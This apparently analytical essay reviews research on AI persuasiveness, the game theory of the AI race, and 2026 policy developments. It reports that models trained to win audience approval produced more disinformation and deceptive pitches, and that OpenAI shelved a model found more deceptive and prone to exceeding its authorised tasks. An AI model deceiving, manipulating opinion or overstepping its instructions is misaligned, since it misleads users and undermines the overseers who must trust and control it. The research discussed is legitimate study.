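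AI is now more persuasive in written conversation than the best humans researchers have found. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI. The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

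| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

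But the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which was not what Raskin expected. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people's opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

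Tailoring arguments to the individual, which Harris and Raskin feared, has so far added little persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person raised its persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The same instruction cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from roughly 80 to 60 per cent, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

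AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the conversation that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, which suggests that the AI mobilised supporters more than it converted others.

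Most of the effect on opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the debates with AI and human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Moloch's Bargain

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou studied how training a model to win an audience affects its honesty. Harris says something similar happened with engagement on social media. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the two models on the winners. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the audience's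 reasons.

The trained models produced more misleading or harmful content in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although they were instructed to be truthful. In the most striking case, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while its posts won 57.5 per cent of their contests against the untrained model's. Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the same training, and its posts also became more popular.

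The trade-off between sales and honesty is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced Llama's 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of pitches. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more often, so some of the harm may be a side effect of training that is unrelated to success. The audience was also mostly artificial, though in a check on Llama's sales pitches, real people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

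So training for approval can produce deception that nobody asked for, at least in small models. This finding supports Harris's account of how social media went wrong. The experiment doesn't show that competition would force companies to train their models this way, because El and Zou chose the training goal themselves.

### The last human election

Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that in later elections humans would still run as figureheads, but whoever had more computing power would win. Campaigns would use AI to write and test messages, and run bots that spent six years befriending voters to persuade them. The claim is about elections from 2028 on, so an uneventful 2024 election would not refute it.

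The experiments nearest to a real election give mixed support. Scientific American reports that more than 2,000 American adults talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their support shifted by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points, while similar chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10. The American effect was probably smaller because voters had already heard most of the arguments, and a drop from 90 to 88.5 in support for a candidate would not change someone's vote.

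These effects were also measured in people who agreed to the conversation. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to talk to its chatbot, and each moved by 10 points, the average shift across the electorate would be half a point. If that shift faded as in the follow-up above, less than a tenth of a point would remain some months later. Half a point can decide a close race if the conversations happen in the last week, but rival campaigns can use chatbots too.

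The part about computing power looks wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times the computing power makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. A small free model that can run on a laptop did about as well as one of those versions after extra training for persuasion. More computing power would still allow more conversations, but a campaign would have to find people willing to have them.

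### The race to intimacy

None of these experiments tested the bot that befriends a voter for six years. The persuaders were strangers, and most conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. Since the effects fade, a chatbot that someone talks to every evening could matter much more than one that wins a single argument. The race to intimacy is therefore the most important of the talk's predictions to check.

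Some companies aim for that. Harris's example in the talk was Replika, which builds chatbots to be people's best friends. The best-known case of harm involves Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, and other families sued later. In November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

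So Harris and Raskin were right that companies would sell intimacy and that children would be among the customers. But a few lawsuits are not enough evidence to tell whether chatbots have become the closest relationship for more than a small minority.

The case also gives some support to the liability proposal, since a company gave up part of its business while families were suing it. Politicians and the press were criticising it at the same time, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. A teenager shut out of one service can try another, so the race continues unless every company in it faces the same liability.

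## Whether the AI race is a trap, and whether it can be stopped

Schmachtenberger and Harris both assume the AI labs are in a trap. In the five-lab example they are, because rushing adds 3 to a lab's own payoff and subtracts only 1 from each lab's. With other payoffs, the same labs would race for different reasons or not at all, and stopping them would take different measures.

### Changing the payoffs

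Suppose each lab that rushes gains 3 but lowers every lab's payoff by 4, including its own. Rushing then leaves a lab 1 worse off whatever the others do, and if all five rush, each ends at −17. A lab that understands these payoffs holds back without a fine, even when all its rivals are rushing. Racing under these payoffs is a mistake that better information would correct.

Even so, if each of the five labs has a 20 per cent chance of underestimating the harm from rushing badly enough to rush, and the labs err independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will rush. A lab that rushes lowers each of the others' payoffs by 4, so a government might still want to regulate.

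Now suppose the cost is 1 again, but the gain depends on the rivals. Rushing gains a lab 0.5 when no other lab rushes and 3 when at least one does, perhaps because speed mainly keeps customers from leaving for a faster competitor. If the rivals all hold back, a lab loses 0.5 by rushing, so it holds back too. If even one rival rushes, a lab ends up 2 better off by rushing, so everybody rushes, and both outcomes are stable.

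| | Original example | Each rush costs every lab 4 | Gain depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of rushing if no rival rushes | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Advantage of rushing if a rival rushes | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Each lab's result if none rush | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each lab's result if all rush | −2 | −17 | −2 |

When both outcomes are stable, trust can lead labs to hold back, as a fine does in the original example. But a lab should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that all four rivals will. If the rivals decide independently, it must be about 95 per cent sure of each. Inspectors who showed every lab what the others were doing might provide that much confidence, even without the power to punish.

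### Arms race or suicide race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) used similar games to argue that competitors may have no good reason to race. In each game, two players with 10 units of wealth each decide whether to build something that costs 1 unit. In her arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's wealth, so it is always better to build. In her suicide race, if either player builds, both lose everything. Building is then a mistake even when the rival builds, because the player has lost the 10 units anyway and would only waste another 1.

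In her third game, if anyone builds AI, there is a 50 per cent chance that it destroys everything. A player who builds alone can expect to lose 1, while a player loses nothing if neither builds. If the rival builds, a player can expect to lose 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each player does best to copy the other. This seems to weaken Grace's argument, since the median answers in her own surveys of AI researchers were 5 and 10 per cent. However, her game treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival, and she says she made the numbers up. If extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing, then even at a 10 per cent risk each player does better to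 hold back as long as the rival does.

In this game, a second builder adds no risk, so a worse payoff for extinction doesn't change the best reply to a rival who is already building. In reality, a second builder probably would add some risk, because competitors push each other to move faster. But a leader who believes the other side will build regardless can accept every warning about extinction and still race.

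Grace partly answers that leader with a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety. She supposes that the opponent puts all its effort into speed, that unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and that one player's safety work is half as useful to the other. The player's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. The result depends on the opponent using the safety work, and Grace calls her models flawed.

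She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back, sometimes without a treaty, including human cloning and geoengineering. These examples show that restraint is common, but a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage, while an AI lab can win customers within months.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. It describes several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities' efforts are not evidence that the horses are worth having. Similarly, the speed of the AI labs shows that they believe they are in a race, but they may be wrong.

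### Talk of a race

Where both outcomes are stable, the players' beliefs about each other decide which one they get. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of a real race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. A government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing will stop trusting that rival to hold back. In the original five-lab example, such talk would change nothing, because each lab gains by rushing, whatever it believes about the others.

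Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race between America and China for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He gives the rest of his position in the title of his own piece, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

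Transformer gives evidence for this view. China's main national AI plan aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. Beijing has not pooled its computing power, which a serious state project would require. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's account was a sales pitch.

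Public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, though, and several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI. China's restraint may also come partly from a shortage of advanced chips, in which case it could end when the shortage does. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concluded in October that only Washington seemed to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence.

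If these accounts are right, the race is mostly among American companies, and the US government could slow it by law without China's agreement. It would also risk less by acting first than Schmachtenberger supposes.

### China and the cost of waiting

Many people in Washington believe the opposite. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, Lawfare reports, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

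Harris and Raskin answered this objection in their 2023 talk. They argued that reckless release would make America lose to China, because it would leave society too divided and confused to govern itself, as they believed social media had begun to do. In terms of the payoffs above, they were saying that rushing does a country more harm than good. They added that the Chinese government distrusted large language models because it couldn't control them, and that Chinese developers followed American ones, so slower release in America would slow China too.

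The reply's claim about China's caution became less convincing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which prompted new calls for deregulation in Washington. The reply also covers only public release, which is all Harris and Raskin wanted to slow at the time. It doesn't address worries about Chinese weapons, since an army can use AI without releasing it to the public.

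Katzke and Futerman (2024) give that general a better answer in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. On those assumptions, a country that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to attack before the rival wins, and a winner that hurried may lose control of the superintelligence it built. They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, as the five labs do when both outcomes are stable. The general still has to know that China has stopped, but he can no longer assume that winning is safe.

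The other common objection to delaying AI is that, if it will cure diseases, people will die waiting for it. In *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, Omoro reports Harris's reply that the height of the "skyscraper of benefits" won't matter if AI can destroy the foundations. That is true if the harm is a catastrophe, but it doesn't help anyone weigh lesser harms, such as more convincing scams, against a delayed cancer drug.

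About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would, in expectation, save more of the people now living than it would lose if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Grace's list of restrained technologies includes human trials of vaccines against strep A, which American regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She cites this to show that caution is possible, but it also shows that caution can last for decades and might lead to many deaths.

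### Harris's narrow path

By his 2025 TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris was worried about how AI's power would be distributed as well as how hastily it was being developed. He described two ways of distributing it. "Let it rip" gives advanced AI to everyone, including people who want to hack a hospital or make a pathogen, and ends in chaos. "Lock it down" leaves it with a few companies or governments and ends in dystopia. He wanted a "narrow path" between them on which power comes with responsibility, much like Schmachtenberger's third attractor.

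He also argued that believing the race is inevitable helps make it so, because developers who think everyone else will build regardless have every reason to race. He said that "clarity creates agency", meaning that if everyone understood that the present course was "insane", and knew that the others understood it too, the rational choice would be to coordinate.

This is correct when both outcomes are stable, but wrong about a true multipolar trap. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma fully understand their position and still confess. So Harris's hope doesn't quite fit his diagnosis. If the labs are in the kind of trap that he and Raskin described in 2023, shared understanding isn't enough, and they also need a penalty.

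One of Harris's precedents is the nuclear test ban of 1963. Governments banned explosions in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from far away, but not underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Restraint on editing human embryos, his other example, needed less trust because the children would be of no military use for twenty years. Training an AI system takes place indoors and may bring an advantage quickly, so it has more in common with the underground tests.

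In his talk, Harris proposed measures including product liability, limits on AI companions for children, protection for whistleblowers and action against mass surveillance. These are far more modest than the problem, and a single country could adopt them all without falling behind in the AI race.

In September 2026, Harris told TMZ (*A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle*) that new test results had frightened the chief executives and their scientists. He thought pressure from the public and Congress could bring the companies together, and that other countries could force America and China to cooperate. He includes egos among the causes of the race, so fear of a rival's gains can't be the whole explanation. A founder who wants to be the one who builds superintelligence might race even when racing gives no advantage.

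The Center for Humane Technology also supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of principles published in March 2026 whose signatories range from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon. They want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This goes well beyond the 2023 talk, in which Harris and Raskin wanted research to continue. The signatories also oppose AI monopolies, so they are trying to avoid both of Harris's bad endings.

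In a poll published with the declaration, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. That suggests a politician could propose a ban and survive politically. But the principles don't specify how anyone would detect a secret project, or what would happen to a country that ran one.

### What the lab employees asked for

Harris often points to the labs' own staff. In September he said that 1,300 employees of the top labs had signed a letter "saying we need to slow down frontier development", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026). He was describing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, and he overstated it. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated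 AI development", but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down.

The figure of 1,300 is less of a problem. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the count on the day of publication, and a later copy of the letter has 1,171 names, so the total may well have reached 1,300 by September. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also describes the letter as Harris does. Some signatories go further than the letter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

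The letter's actual wording supports Harris's diagnosis better than his paraphrase does. Its signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, state that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. A lab in the original example would likewise keep racing while voting for the fine.

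Anthropic has also acted on this reasoning. According to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, the company removed a safety commitment from its policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan signed the letter too. Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) notes that Amodei called for a collective effort to slow down in September, after a researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with human lives.

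The letter makes it harder to believe that the people building these systems think an unrestrained race is good for everyone. But none of this proves that the labs are in a trap. Labs that would hold back if they trusted one another would sign such a letter, but so would a lab that wrongly believed it had no choice but to race. Signing also commits nobody to anything.

### Restraint and agreement in 2026

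Competition doesn't force a lab to release everything it builds. In September 2026 OpenAI decided by itself to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

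But OpenAI had held back only one release, and it may have given up little by doing so, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The company kept developing models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the race continued. A harder test of a lab's restraint would be withholding a model that its customers wanted but that endangered everyone else. Rivals also could not check how much restraint OpenAI had shown, since the company ran the tests and set the standards itself.

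The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a small step towards checking what AI companies do. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

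The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. In the original five-lab example, the accord would be worthless because a lab gains 2 by breaking an unenforced promise. Where both outcomes are stable, honest audits could be enough, but only if rivals see the results and the auditors check whether the company is racing, which it can do even with excellent internal controls. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client.

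Even less is in place between governments. Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

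The talks suggest that America and China can at least discuss restraint. In September, Axios reported, the United States had already announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could build some trust, because each side can compare what it hears with what it already knows. Slowing down would take much more, including a written account of what the guardrails forbid, because without one neither government can catch the other breaking them.
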